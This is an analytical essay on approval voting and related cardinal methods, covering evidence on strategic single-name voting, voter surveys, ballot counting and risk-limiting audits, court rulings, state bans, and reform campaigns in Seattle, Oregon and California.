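In July 2016 the Independent Voter Network, a news site for independents, surveyed nearly 32,000 people about the presidential race. The respondents, who were not a random sample, chose one candidate and then filled in an approval ballot, on which they approved an average of only 1.25 candidates. Gary Johnson, the Libertarian, led Jill Stein of the Greens by 35 to 31 percent on the first ballot, but Stein led by 49 to 47 on the second. Some of the change came from the 12 percent who had written in a name on the first ballot and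 couldn't on the second. FairVote warns that Johnson supporters who also approved Stein may have defeated their own candidate, and that more of them would not have approved Stein in a binding election. That is probably true of a race this close, but it doesn't apply to supporters of candidates who are far behind.

The theory of strategic approval voting predicts this difference, because a front-runner's supporter usually loses little by marking only one name. Smith gives the opposite example of a Fargo voter in 2022 who liked Hukun Dabar best and Mahoney second. Dabar finished fourth, so a ballot for Dabar alone had no effect on the race between Mahoney and Preston. Smith estimates that 61 percent of voters favoured Mahoney or Preston and could sensibly have marked only one name. That figure is the two candidates' share of all marks, so it is only a rough guide to first choices.

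Smith also argues that Fargo's voters were close to the best possible strategy because they averaged 1.59 marks. By his estimate, the best strategy calls for 1.4 to 1.9. That range is wide, and the corrected average of 1.37 falls just below it. Even an average within the range would prove little, since an electorate can have the right average while many individuals vote against their own interests.

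Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election* allows a better test because it gives the number of ballots for each of the 15 possible combinations of candidates. The table below counts Cara Spencer and Tishaura Jones, who advanced, as front-runners and Michael Butler and Andrew Jones as trailing candidates.

| Names marked | Ballots | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer only | 14,588 | 41.7 |
| Tishaura Jones only | 6,730 | 19.3 |
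| Both front-runners only | 2,337 | 6.7 |
| One front-runner and at least one trailing candidate | 7,870 | 22.5 |
| Both front-runners and at least one trailing candidate | 788 | 2.3 |
| Trailing candidates only | 2,632 | 7.5 |

Ninety-one percent of the 23,482 people who marked a single name marked one of the front-runners. Among the 11,290 people who marked a trailing candidate, 8,658 (77 percent) also marked a front-runner. This pattern is consistent with people using extra marks mainly when they needed them.

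The 77 percent is an upper limit, however, because the records don't show which candidate each voter liked best. Some of the 8,658 must have preferred Spencer or Jones and also approved Butler. If half of them did, the share of trailing candidates' real supporters who also approved a front-runner falls to 62 percent. The last row of the table doesn't depend on knowing voters' favourites. It shows that only 7.5 percent of voters approved neither of the two leading candidates.

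The St. Louis results also suggest that a front-runner's supporters can lose something by approving no one else. Two candidates advanced in March, and Spencer was so far ahead that the open question was whether Jones or Butler would join her. Nearly half of all ballots, 16,970, marked neither Jones nor Butler, and most of those marked only Spencer. These voters gave up their say over her opponent, though many may not have cared who it was. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* similarly argues that the 2021 average of 1.6 marks per ballot was low for an election with two places to fill. It adds that the city's leading newspaper had endorsed two candidates, and that David Kimball, a political scientist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, found multiple marks more common in majority-white wards than in majority-Black ones, as MCI Maps did.

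Some voters approve only one candidate for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Irwin Feerst, the IEEE's dissident candidate, finished last in 1988, so his supporters had the most to gain from approving a second candidate. But 68 percent of them approved nobody else, compared with 33 to 38 percent of each rival's supporters. In Oregon in 2016, 76 percent of Donald Trump's supporters approved only him, compared with 53 percent of Hillary Clinton's and 40 percent of Bernie Sanders's. Sanders and Trump were the two leaders, so their supporters should have behaved similarly if strategy alone explained their choices. People who back an outsider often dislike all the alternatives, so approving one candidate accurately reflects their views.

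### What voters said

Opponents of approval voting commissioned a poll in Fargo that asked people why they had marked only one name. About 30 percent of those who marked one name gave strategic reasons, and 57 percent said the ballot reflected their sincere opinion. FairVote dates the 30 percent to 2020 in one passage, but in another lists it with a finding that 60 percent marked one name for mayor, a race that Fargo held in 2022. The second passage also seems to apply the 30 percent to all respondents. FairVote's page doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

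If 60 percent of voters marked one name and 30 percent of those did so strategically, then 18 percent of all voters held back a mark for strategic reasons. If the 30 percent refers to all voters, then half of those who marked one name did so strategically. Either way, a substantial minority of voters behaved as FairVote says approval voters will, though the poll's 57 percent suggests that most of those who marked one name did not.

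Only 51 percent of respondents correctly identified what approval voting is, so some may have marked just one name because they thought they had only one vote. Better instructions might reduce this problem.

Steven Hill, who wrote against approval voting before a 2022 referendum in Seattle, cited a study in which 24 percent of voters said they had marked only one candidate for fear of hurting their favourite. Hill doesn't name the study in the passage Smith quotes. The figure comes between discussions of St. Louis and Fargo, so it's unclear which city the study covered. In the same passage, Hill quotes Mike Montplaisir, who ran Fargo's elections, as saying he had marked only one name himself because adding another "is like taking a vote away" from his first choice.

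The Center for Election Science and the polling firm Change Research asked a different set of questions. They surveyed 505 likely Fargo voters on June 3–8, 2020, and weighted the answers by demographics and past vote. The election was by mail and ended on June 9, so some respondents may not have voted yet. Raleigh reports the results:

| Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Approval voting was easy | 71 |
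| Could vote for a favourite without worrying about electability | 69 |
| Liked it overall | 62 |
| Comfortable with it | 62 |
| Could vote for favourites without fear of spoiling the election | 59 |
| Considered more candidates than usual | 30 |

These answers are compatible with the opponents' poll. The Center asked whether voters felt free to mark a favourite, while the opponents asked why they hadn't marked anyone else as well. A voter could truthfully tell the Center that they weren't worried about electability and tell the opponents' pollster that a second mark seemed too risky.

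The satisfaction figures have limits. The survey's sponsor promotes approval voting, and nobody asked the same questions about plurality, which voters might also call easy. The 62 percent who liked approval voting is close to the 63.5 percent who had voted to adopt it, so using it may not have changed many minds. Among Democrats, 81 percent agreed that they could vote for a favourite without worrying about electability, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. *Approval Voting in North Dakota*, a March 2025 fact sheet for legislators, still relied on this survey, although Fargo had held two more approval elections since.

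Change Research also polled St. Louis in March 2021. According to The Center for Election Science's *St. Louis, MO*, 81 percent of voters appreciated the method's simplicity, 67 percent appreciated being able to express their preferences without worrying about electability, and 60 percent wanted to use it for other offices. The Center doesn't give the sample size there. In an October 2019 poll, 53 percent of 502 registered St. Louis voters said approval voting would make them more likely to vote in city elections, but turnout totals since then show no such rise, which is a reason not to take such answers too literally.

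### Oregon's two approval ballots

FairVote's best evidence that voters withhold approvals comes from the Independent Party of Oregon. In its 2016 online vote, 1,549 people marked an average of about 1.4 options from a list of seven presidential candidates and "none of the above". On the same kind of ballot, they marked an average of nearly four out of five proposals on government transparency. Every proposal had at least 66 percent support, and more than 87 percent supported further disclosure by lobbyists.

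FairVote concludes that people freely approve several options unless a second approval could hurt their first choice. The comparison shows that voters could understand the ballot and were willing to fill it in, but it can't distinguish fear of hurting a favourite from dislike of the other candidates. The five transparency proposals are compatible and appeal to the same people, while Trump, Clinton, Sanders and Ted Cruz were rivals whom many voters strongly disliked. A person could therefore support every proposal and sincerely approve of only one candidate.

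FairVote identifies a real risk in the result. Sanders beat Trump by 19 votes, and 24 people had marked both. If 20 of them had preferred Trump and left Sanders off, Trump would have finished first. But the party required more than 50 percent for a nomination, and Sanders had 31 percent, so holding back marks mainly made a nomination less likely. A better test would also ask the same voters to rate the candidates, to show how many left out someone they rated highly.

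### Why rankings are a poor yardstick

Supporters of approval voting and of ranked-choice voting both compare how often voters approve only one candidate with how often they rank only one, and each side chooses examples that suit it. FairVote reports that 71 percent of voters have ranked more than one candidate in American ranked-choice elections since 2004. The Center for Election Science compares San Francisco's 2007 mayoral election, where 53 percent of ballots ranked only one of 12 candidates, with the 2002 French experiment, where 11 percent approved only one of 16.

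The French ballots didn't count, so approving a second candidate could do no harm. In San Francisco, 89 percent of the ballots that ranked only one candidate were for Gavin Newsom, the overwhelming favourite, whose supporters had little reason to rank anyone else. By the Center's own figures, only 16.5 percent of voters in Burlington, Vermont, ranked just one of the six candidates in 2009.

Even if the elections were well matched, the two figures would measure different things. A second ranking can't hurt the first choice and shows only that the voter prefers that candidate to those ranked lower or left off. An approval is a full vote and, taken literally, means the voter finds the candidate acceptable. FairVote cites a poll of 1,000 likely Republican voters in 2016 in which more than nine in ten ranked all 11 candidates, though few of them can have found all 11 acceptable.

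Ranked ballots keep information that approval ballots lose. In 2025, for example, 3,125 people approved both Spencer and Tishaura Jones, and their ballots don't show which one they preferred. FairVote also points to a 2021 aldermanic race in Ward 17, where the leader had 69 percent approval in March but lost the April runoff to a candidate who had 46 percent. Voters who had approved both could have contributed to the reversal, but so could higher turnout, since about 30 percent more people voted citywide in April.

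Counting the ballots that distinguish between the last two candidates gives a fairer comparison, because it includes only the preferences that can decide the winner. In the 2025 St. Louis primary, 29,188 of 34,945 ballots (84 percent) marked exactly one of Spencer and Jones. In Dartmouth's 2006 ranked-choice election for student president, 2,040 of 2,435 ballots (also 84 percent) still counted in the final round. Two elections this different can't establish that the methods perform alike, but they show that an electorate in which two-thirds of voters mark only one name can express a preference between the final two as often as one that ranks candidates.

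## Counting, auditing and the law

An election office that adopts approval voting mainly has to change the instruction above the race and the machine setting that rejects a race with too many marks. Score, STAR and ranked-choice ballots require more changes.

### Equipment and cost

Cass County's finance director, Michael Montplaisir, reported no major change in administration and no new certification of voting machines. The Center for Election Science concluded that the switch was essentially free. *No, Approval Voting Would Not Start Sooner than Ranked Choice Voting* (Durning, 2022) also reports that the county's election coordinator confirmed she had recertified nothing, even though Durning runs Sightline, a Seattle think tank that favours ranked-choice voting.

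St. Louis held its first approval primary four months after adopting the method. Fargo took 19 months (not seven, as Durning reports), probably because its next regular city election was that far off. Ranked-choice voting can also be introduced quickly. By Durning's count, 25 of the 34 American jurisdictions that had introduced it in the previous decade took a year or less.

State certification rules matter as much as the method. North Dakota's secretary of state can approve substantive changes without new tests, and Missouri doesn't require a federally accredited laboratory. Washington State requires laboratory certification, state testing, the secretary of state's authorisation and local tests. Julie Wise, the elections director for King County, which includes Seattle, told Durning that approval voting would change the instructions but not the overall ballot. But she was unsure what certification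 it would need, and nobody had budgeted for the work. Campaigners insisted that the county's software was already authorised to count approvals. Switching to approval voting could fairly be called free in Fargo, North Dakota, but it may not be free elsewhere.

The Columbian, a Washington newspaper, reports that ranked-choice voting needs new counting software, new ballots and a decision on how many candidates people may rank. Score and STAR ballots physically resemble ranked ballots more than approval ballots. With ten candidates and scores from 0 to 5, the ballot has a grid of 60 ovals instead of a column of ten. The machine has to read each row as a separate question, and for STAR it also has to compare the rows. Fargo's experience is of little use for estimating what that would cost.

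Election offices that adopt any of these methods for some races usually have to print those races on the same ballot as ordinary ones. North Dakota's secretary of state argued that the state's machines couldn't count ranked and ordinary races on one ballot, but other states' equipment can. Maine's general-election ballots contain both, according to the legislative order in the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court* (2026), though legislators there called the mixture potentially confusing. King County Elections plans the same arrangement for Seattle's ranked-choice primaries. Approval races are easier than ranked ones for machines to count alongside ordinary races, but perhaps not easier for voters, who may, out of habit, mark several names in a race that allows only one.

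### Totals that add up

Under approval voting, each precinct can post one total per candidate, and anybody can add up the totals. Ranked-choice voting doesn't work this way, because a precinct can't know which ballots to transfer until officials know who came last overall. In Maine, local officials report only first choices, and the secretary of state runs the later rounds centrally.

A precinct could in principle publish enough numbers for outsiders to work out any winner. The table shows how many numbers this takes with ten candidates.

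| Method | Numbers per precinct | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or score voting | 10 | One total per candidate |
| Majority Judgment, six grades | 60 | Each candidate's count of each grade |
| STAR voting | 100 | 10 score totals, and for each of 45 pairs the voters preferring either candidate |
| Ranked-choice voting | 5,110 | Each candidate's votes against every possible set of remaining rivals |

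Officials can instead publish the cast vote records, which let anyone with suitable software rerun a ranked count. But simple totals are easier to check on election night and make an error in one precinct easier to trace.

Approval voting needs one extra number, the count of people who voted in the race. Without it, nobody can calculate an approval rate, which is how Fargo's percentages became confused. The Utah Forward Party published the number of votes and the number of voters when it chose a replacement for a state senator in December 2025. Ballotpedia's *Approval Voting* reports 2,308 votes from 1,324 voters, with 625 for the winner, Emily Buss, or 47.2 percent of voters.

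### Extra marks as mistakes and as tampering

Under plurality, a second mark in a race for one office is an overvote, which voids the vote in that race. A scanner at a polling place can return the ballot to the voter, but people who vote by mail usually get no such warning. Approval voting eliminates this kind of spoiled vote. The gain is probably small, since the two Fargo precincts with detailed returns had few overvotes in their single-seat races in 2020.

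Under approval voting, however, an accidental extra mark counts as a vote, and so does one that somebody adds later. Suppose a person with access to the paper ballots wants X to beat Y. Under plurality, adding a mark for X to one of Y's ballots spoils it, and Y loses a vote. Under approval voting, the same mark gives X a vote. X gains one vote on Y in both cases, so the fraud is no more powerful, but it is harder to notice because a pile of overvotes looks suspicious and a pile of ballots with two approvals looks normal.

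Score and STAR ballots offer some protection against added marks, since two scores in the same row are an obvious error. But if a blank counts as 0, filling it in later leaves a valid ballot. On ranked ballots, voters can make other errors, such as skipping rankings. Under the Minneapolis rules that Minnesota Chief Justice Magnuson (2009) describes in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. City of Minneapolis*, if a voter skips one ranking, the next one is counted instead, but if a voter skips two, no later rankings count.

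### Checking the count with a sample

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. About 15 American states required or authorised such audits by 2023, according to *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023).

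The statistician Philip Stark found a way to audit many voting methods with the same test, which he named SHANGRLA. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, breaks a result into comparisons between a reported winner and a reported loser. For each comparison, a ballot gets a number:

- 1 if it marks the winner and not the loser,
- 0 if it marks the loser and not the winner,
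- 1/2 if it marks both or neither.

The winner beat the loser exactly when the average over all ballots is above 1/2. The same test works unchanged for approval ballots. In the 100-voter example, B had 70 approvals, A had 60 and C had 40, so the average is 0.55 for B over A and 0.65 for B over C. The closer an average is to 1/2, the more ballots auditors generally need to check.

*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) describes the audit procedure. Auditors draw ballots at random, update every comparison, and stop checking each one once the evidence for it is strong enough. If some comparisons remain unsettled, they keep drawing, up to a full hand count, which replaces the reported result if the two differ. In a race for several seats, auditors compare every winner with every loser, so Fargo's 2022 commission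 race, with two winners and 13 losers, would have needed 26 comparisons.

For score voting, each ballot gets the winner's score minus the loser's, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Stark also treats STAR as a sum of points, which covers the choice of finalists. The runoff needs one more comparison, which gives each ballot 1, 0 or 1/2. In the 100-voter example, the averages are 0.606 for B over C on points, 0.548 for A over C on points, and 0.66 for B over A in the runoff.

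The closest of these, A over C, decides only who loses to B in the runoff, because B would also beat C by 60 to 40. Auditors could skip it by confirming that B outscored C, which puts B in the runoff whoever the other finalist is, and that B beats each rival head to head. The closest average would then be 0.60, and the audit should be shorter. In an approval primary like the one in St. Louis, auditors could not skip the comparison for second place, because second place is part of the result.

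Auditors can also check ranked-choice counts, as San Francisco did in a November 2019 pilot of the SHANGRLA method. These audits rely on more awkward comparisons, such as whether one candidate has more first choices than another has mentions at any rank. If the comparisons hold, the reported winner is correct, but they can fail even when the winner is correct. Ranked counts for several seats are harder still to audit. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) examines a 2021 Minneapolis race for two seats, where confirming only the elimination of the write-ins and one minor candidate would take a sample of 69 ballots.

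These audits compare the machines' count with the paper ballots, so none of them would catch a mark that somebody added to a ballot. Stark therefore insists that officials must also keep the ballots secure and be able to show that they have.

### When one majority takes every seat

In a race for several seats, approval voting lets a united majority win all of them. Suppose 100 voters, 55 from one group and 45 from another, are filling three seats. If the larger group approves only its own three candidates, each gets 55 votes and the other side's candidates get at most 45.

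Ordinary multi-seat plurality, in which voters may mark as many names as there are seats, has the same problem, except that the majority can still split its votes. Suppose 55 majority voters in a three-seat race spread their 165 votes evenly over six candidates, who get an average of 27.5 each. A minority of 45 voters with exactly three candidates then wins every seat with 45 votes each. Under approval voting the majority can mark all six of its candidates, which prevents the minority from winning every seat but also removes its best chance of winning any by concentrating its votes.

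Proportional methods avoid both outcomes. Under the Minneapolis version of ranked-choice voting, a candidate for one of three seats needs just over a quarter of the votes, here 26, so 45 united voters are sure of a seat. A proportional approval count can do the same by reducing a ballot's weight each time it helps elect a candidate. After the majority wins the first seat, its 55 ballots count half, or 27.5, so the smaller group's 45 win the second. Those 45 then also count half, and the majority wins the third seat by 27.5 to 22.5.

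In 2024 Fargo's voters elected a conservative and a liberal, rather than splitting into two disciplined blocs. The danger that a majority bloc will win every seat is greatest where voting follows race. In the United States, federal and state voting-rights laws let minority voters challenge election systems that shut them out. A federal voting-rights lawsuit led Eastpointe, Michigan, to replace its citywide multi-seat plurality elections with proportional ranked-choice voting.

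It is less clear whether approval voting is vulnerable to a legal challenge in single-seat races. A law firm hired by the think tank Sightline warned that a majority bloc in a top-two primary could choose both finalists, where under plurality it could usually advance only one, though the firm thought a successful challenge possible but unlikely (Sightline 2022). Clay Shentrup, an advocate of approval voting, replied that the fault in Eastpointe was that a majority could fill several seats, which can't happen when there is only one. Shentrup is right about who wins the seat, because a united majority would win the November runoff under plurality too, but the minority can still lose its place in that runoff.

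Ranked-choice voting has a clearer legal record on voting rights than approval voting. According to Sightline (2024), it was explicitly named as a remedy for voting-rights violations in a June 2023 case in Washington's Supreme Court. Approval voting's supporters have pointed out that Fargo and St. Louis used their method without a lawsuit, but The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, noted that Yakima's elections violated voters' rights for decades before anybody could afford to sue.

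### "One person, one vote"

The most common legal objection is that approval voting gives more votes to people who mark more names. Kamau Chege, who directs an alliance seeking better representation for people of color in Washington, told Axios that approval voting might violate "one person, one vote" (*Seattle's election reform showdown*, 2022).

Supporters reply that everyone has the same power because every voter may mark every candidate. No ballot can change the gap between any two candidates by more than one vote, however many candidates the voter marks. In a four-candidate race, if one voter marks only A and another marks B, C and D, each candidate gains one vote and the two ballots cancel out.

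A court has rejected a voting method closely related to approval voting. In April 1915 Duluth, Minnesota, elected a municipal judge on a ballot with three columns, for a first choice, a second choice and any number of additional choices. Officials counted first choices, and if nobody had a majority they added the second choices. If there was still no majority, they added all the others, and the candidate with the most marks won. The last stage was effectively an approval count. The 12,313 voters made 18,860 marks that counted, about 1.5 each, which is close to the St. Louis average a century later.

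William Smallwood won on the combined total, although William Windom had the most first choices. In *Brown v. Smallwood*, Justice Dibell (1915) held for the Minnesota Supreme Court that the method was unconstitutional. He wrote that "vote" in the state constitution had always meant one choice, and that it was wrong for one person to vote for a candidate while another voted for three against that candidate. He complained that the result "was not a voting of man against man". In a follow-up case, the court held that Smallwood had not been elected.

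The cancelling ballots rebut Dibell's arithmetic but not his complaint that supporting additional candidates may harm a first choice. Approval voting has the same problem, which means it fails the later-no-harm criterion. Justice Hallam, dissenting, would have upheld the system, noting that only candidates had complained, never a voter. Other courts also disagreed with Dibell, including New Jersey's, which had just upheld a similar method.

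Opponents cited *Brown* against ranked-choice voting in Minneapolis, but the same court let the method stand. Magnuson explained that Duluth had counted several votes from one person at the same time, so that later choices worked against the first, whereas ranked-choice voting counts only one at a time. Approval voting shares with Duluth's method every feature that he used to distinguish it from ranked-choice voting.

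Under ranked-choice voting, ranking a candidate higher can sometimes make that candidate lose, which never happens under approval voting. This defect did not trouble the court. Magnuson answered that any process for narrowing a field can do this, including the city's old primaries, and that nobody had shown how often it happens. So Minnesota's judges gave legal weight to later-no-harm and very little to the rule that support should never hurt a candidate, and they did not fully explain why voters need one more than the other.

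Maine's justices again read "vote" narrowly in April 2026, when they unanimously advised the legislature that ranked-choice voting for governor and the state legislature would violate the state constitution. The constitution has towns count the votes once and gives the office to whoever has a plurality. Alaska's Supreme Court had upheld ranked-choice voting in 2022, but the Maine justices declined to follow it because Alaska's constitution doesn't specify how to count votes. Approval voting would meet the requirement of a single count, but it might still be unconstitutional because the Maine Supreme Judicial Court described a vote as "a single choice".

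Wolk and colleagues defend STAR differently, arguing that the winner of its runoff has the most votes, as election laws require. The Maine bill similarly described rankings as instructions that lead to a single final vote, but the justices didn't accept that reasoning.

These rulings bind nobody outside their own states, and Maine's opinion is only advisory. But they weaken Brams and Fishburn's claim that no state constitution forbids approval voting. Ordinary statutes can also be an obstacle. The law firm in Sightline's article found a sentence in Washington's primary law that prohibits casting "more than one vote for candidates for a given office", though no court had applied it. The firm found no court decision on approval voting itself.

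### State bans

Legislatures have been a bigger obstacle than courts. No state had banned ranked-choice voting before 2022, and 19 had by late March 2026.

| Year | States | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Florida, Tennessee | 2 |
| 2023 | Idaho, Montana, South Dakota | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma | 11 |
| 2025 | Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, North Dakota, West Virginia, Wyoming | 17 |
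| 2026 (to March) | Indiana, Ohio | 19 |

Ballotpedia's *More states banned ranked-choice voting in 2024 than any other year* lists the ten states that had passed bans as of 2024 and notes that Republicans controlled the legislature in all of them. Pluribus News lists the six from 2025, when Laura Kelly of Kansas became the first Democratic governor to sign a ban. Some counts briefly included Utah, but Ballotpedia (2026) removed it because the only change there was that a pilot programme had expired.

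These counts cover bans on ranked-choice voting, which do not necessarily apply to approval voting. Missouri's amendment also bars approval voting, because it limits voters to as many votes as there are seats, but it exempts St. Louis. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) forbids approval voting by name in local, state and federal races and voids any conflicting city or county ordinance, even under a home rule charter.

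The bill defines approval voting without mentioning scores. Its definition of ranked-choice voting requires rankings and rounds of elimination, which doesn't describe score voting and fits STAR poorly. Read literally, the ban covers neither method, though a court might treat a score as a kind of approval, and other election laws could still prevent their use.

Ohio's law, which the governor signed on March 17, 2026, names only ranked-choice and instant-runoff voting, according to the text quoted in Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting*. It exempts places with home rule powers under the state constitution, because a 1951 Ohio Supreme Court ruling lets municipalities adopt ranked-choice voting. But under the Ohio Revised Code (2026), a city or county that approves ranked-choice voting loses its payments from the state's local government fund for as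 long as the approval lasts. On this wording, an Ohio city that chose approval voting would not lose the money.

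## Campaigns to adopt cardinal methods in Seattle, Oregon and California

Washington, Oregon and California have not banned cardinal methods, so campaigns there show how voters and organisations respond when they are free to adopt them. Seattle voters rejected approval voting in 2022, and three electorates in Oregon have rejected STAR voting. In November 2026 campaigners won permission to collect signatures for approval voting in California's primaries.

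### Seattle's two-question ballot

Seattle elects its mayor, city attorney and council in two rounds. Voters mark one name in the August primary, and the top two candidates advance to the November election. In 2022, Seattle Approves proposed approval voting for the primary. Its founders were Troy Davis, a technology entrepreneur, and Logan Bowers, a cannabis shop owner who had finished sixth in a 2019 council primary. Associated Press' *Initiative to change Seattle elections heads toward ballot* (2022) reports that the group submitted 43,215 signatures and that officials validated 26,942, 422 more than it needed.

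The city council could adopt the initiative, send it to voters, or send it to voters with an alternative. In July 2022 members voted 7 to 2 to add ranked-choice voting as an alternative. Andrew Lewis, who proposed this, doubted that Seattle needed either reform. But he argued that without a second option, a vote against approval voting would be a proxy vote for ranked-choice voting (The Stranger, 2022). Open Primaries, a national group that supports both methods, urged the council not to pit them against each other, according to Governing's *Seattle Will Choose Between Competing Voting Reform Measures*. Bowers accused members of interfering with a measure that would affect their own re-election.

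On the November ballot, voters first decided whether to enact either measure. Whatever their answer, they could then choose between Proposition 1A, for approval voting, and Proposition 1B, for ranked-choice voting. The certified results are in Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1A and 1B*:

| Decision | Option | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the primary? | Yes | 160,141 | 50.95 |
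| | No | 154,169 | 49.05 |
| Which method? | Ranked-choice voting | 215,789 | 75.77 |
| | Approval voting | 69,015 | 24.23 |

Bowers compared this to agreeing to share a pizza before learning whether it would be vegetarian or all meat. The comparison was fair, because voters who liked one of the new methods but preferred the old primary to the other had to guess which method would win before answering the first question. The yes side won by 5,972 votes, so it would have lost if about 3,000 of its voters had voted no. The results therefore don't prove that a majority preferred ranked-choice voting to the old primary.

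It's harder to blame the ballot for approval voting's defeat. Even if everyone who chose it on the second question had voted for it in a yes-or-no contest, it would have needed another 88,000 votes from people who preferred ranked-choice voting or expressed no preference. Some of them would probably have supported it over plurality voting, but the groups they trusted were advising against it.

### Money and endorsements in Seattle

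The approval campaign had a large financial lead until the last weeks. Axios reported more than $300,000 from the Center for Election Science and $135,000 from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FairVote Action, FairVote's campaigning arm, then gave $390,000 to the ranked-choice side. The campaign to keep the old primary raised about $45,000, and 49 percent of voters took its side. (FTX collapsed within days of the election, too late to have influenced many votes.)

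Approval voting was much further behind in endorsements. Ballotpedia lists 32 organisations that supported the ranked-choice measure, including unions, local Democratic parties, environmental groups and the League of Women Voters of Seattle-King County. It lists only the Center for Election Science as supporting approval voting. The League's president, Heather Kelly, told The Stranger (2022) that members were driven more by wanting "the most equitable model we can implement" than by hating approval voting.

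The campaign's practical arguments also became somewhat weaker. Approval voting would have started by 2025, two years before the deadline for ranked-choice voting. But a spokesperson for the county elections office told Axios that the two methods would probably cost about the same to introduce, between $2 million and $4 million, because both needed software updates, staff time and voter education.

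### Whether approval voting favours inoffensive candidates

Groups representing people of colour made the most damaging criticism. Kamau Chege of the Washington Community Alliance argued that August voters are whiter and wealthier than November voters, and that approval ballots would let them pick both finalists for everyone else. He compared the method to ordering pizza for a group, which ends up with plain cheese because nobody objects to it.

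Jazmine Smith (2022), in *The Case Against Approval Voting*, imagined a primary with one candidate hostile to racial justice, two moderates and two progressives. Voters of colour would approve the moderates as protection against the hostile candidate, while white liberals would have no need to approve the progressives, so the two moderates would advance. This can happen even if nobody votes defensively. For example, if 40 of 100 voters approve only the two moderates, 35 approve only the two progressives and 25 approve only the hostile candidate, the moderates still advance.

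| Method | Count | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | H 25, M1 22, P1 20, M2 18, P2 15 | H and M1 |
| Approval voting, each group approving only its own | M1 40, M2 40, P1 35, P2 35, H 25 | M1 and M2 |
| Ranked-choice voting, last three candidates | M1 40, P1 35, H 25 | M1 and P1 |

Under Seattle's version of ranked-choice voting, officials eliminate candidates until two remain. A group with more than a third of the voters is sure of one finalist if its members rank all its candidates above the others, because the last of three remaining candidates can't have more than a third of the votes. Approval voting doesn't guarantee such a group a finalist, although a moderate would probably win in November under all three methods.

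Bowers replied that approval voting makes candidates work harder to appeal to more voters, because supporters don't have to sort themselves into factions. In the example, P1 would finish first if just six of the moderates' supporters also approved P1. So the critics' fear is justified only if the majority rarely approves the minority's candidates, and Seattle had no approval ballots to test this.

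Supporters also pointed out that St. Louis had elected Tishaura Jones, its first Black woman mayor, in its first approval election. Smith answered that Jones was already the favourite, thanks to years of organising by Black residents. That is reasonable, especially since Jones had come within two points of winning under plurality in 2017.

King County Elections plans to hold Seattle's first ranked-choice primary on August 3, 2027, nearly five years after voters approved the method. Officials have been testing ballot designs with voters and planned to start preparing a voter education campaign in late 2026.

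### Three defeats for STAR voting in Oregon

The Equal Vote Coalition, the group behind STAR voting, has run its ballot campaigns in and around Eugene, Oregon. Its first measure, in November 2018, would have replaced Lane County's primaries and general elections for county offices with a single STAR election in November. A similar measure in Eugene in May 2024 covered the mayor, the city council and the board of the local utility. That November, the small city of Oakridge voted on trying STAR in three elections.

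| Electorate | Yes | No | Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane County, November 2018 | 75,807 | 83,450 | 47.6 |
| Eugene, May 2024 | 15,871 | 28,818 | 35.5 |
| Oakridge, November 2024 (early returns) | – | – | 46 |

The first two results come from Ballotpedia's *Lane County, Oregon, Measure 20-290, Score Then Automatic Runoff Voting Method* and *Lane County, Oregon ballot measures*, and the third from Wilk (2024), *Oakridge voters reject 'STAR Voting' proposal*.

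The Equal Vote Coalition's *From the STAR Voting Lane County Campaign* suggested that blank ballots may have been a significant factor in the measure's 2018 defeat, because its preliminary figures showed 20,534 people skipping the question, more than twice the 7,749 votes by which the measure trailed. But about 69 percent of those people would have had to vote yes to change the result, far above the share among people who did vote, so the blanks probably explain little of the defeat.

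The Eugene defeat is more informative because support there had been much higher. More than 54 percent of voters inside the city backed the 2018 measure, according to KLCC (2023), a local public radio station. STAR Voting's *Lane County, OR Voter's Guide for Nov. 6th Election, 2018* reproduces the official voters' guide, which had nine arguments for the measure and none against. In 2024 several voter advocacy groups opposed it. The electorates also differed, because far fewer people vote in a May primary than in a November general election. Still, a fall of almost 20 points suggests that much of the early support was weak and that organised criticism had an effect.

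KLCC's *Eugene could adopt STAR Voting for city elections. How would this work?* (2024) reports opponents' arguments. The League of Women Voters of Oregon said that voters could use polls to withhold stars or to help a weak candidate into the runoff, and that giving stars to other candidates hurts a favourite's chances. Brian Smith of the Tribal Democracy Project feared that people with less time and money would be worse at such tactics. He also objected to trying an untested method on Native communities and communities of colour, saying, "we're not a petri dish".

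Both sides cited the Independent Party of Oregon's 2020 primary for secretary of state, which used STAR. Three Democrats had more first-choice supporters between them than the centrist Independent who reached the runoff, but some left-leaning voters gave stars only to their favourite Democrat, and all three were eliminated. More than a quarter of voters had scored the two finalists equally, so they had no say in the runoff, in which a Republican beat the Independent. Sara Wolk of the Equal Vote Coalition took the result as proof that withholding stars doesn't work. Smith said that the method had punished voters and its advocates had blamed them for it. Both were describing a divided group that lost because its members didn't support one another's candidates. Campaigners will find a new method hard to promote if it prevents vote splitting only when voters use it well.

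After the Eugene vote, Wolk said that people had misunderstood the proposal and that the group would help companies and parties adopt STAR so the public could see it in use (Wilk 2024, *Voters give a thumbs down to proposal for rating-based election system*). In Oakridge, the city administrator personally supported the measure, but opponents again called STAR untested and said the city hadn't fully considered ranked-choice voting. Oakridge voters approved other charter changes by about three to one, so they weren't rejecting change in general.

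### California's approval voting initiative

The Approval Voting for Primary Elections Act would change one ballot instruction in California's state and congressional primaries, so that voters could vote for every candidate they approve of instead of only one. The top two would still advance, and presidential primaries and November elections would stay the same. California Approves, the group behind the act, filed it with the attorney general on September 11, 2026, with Amanda Mahlendorf as its official proponent. The group thanks the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR voting, for its help.

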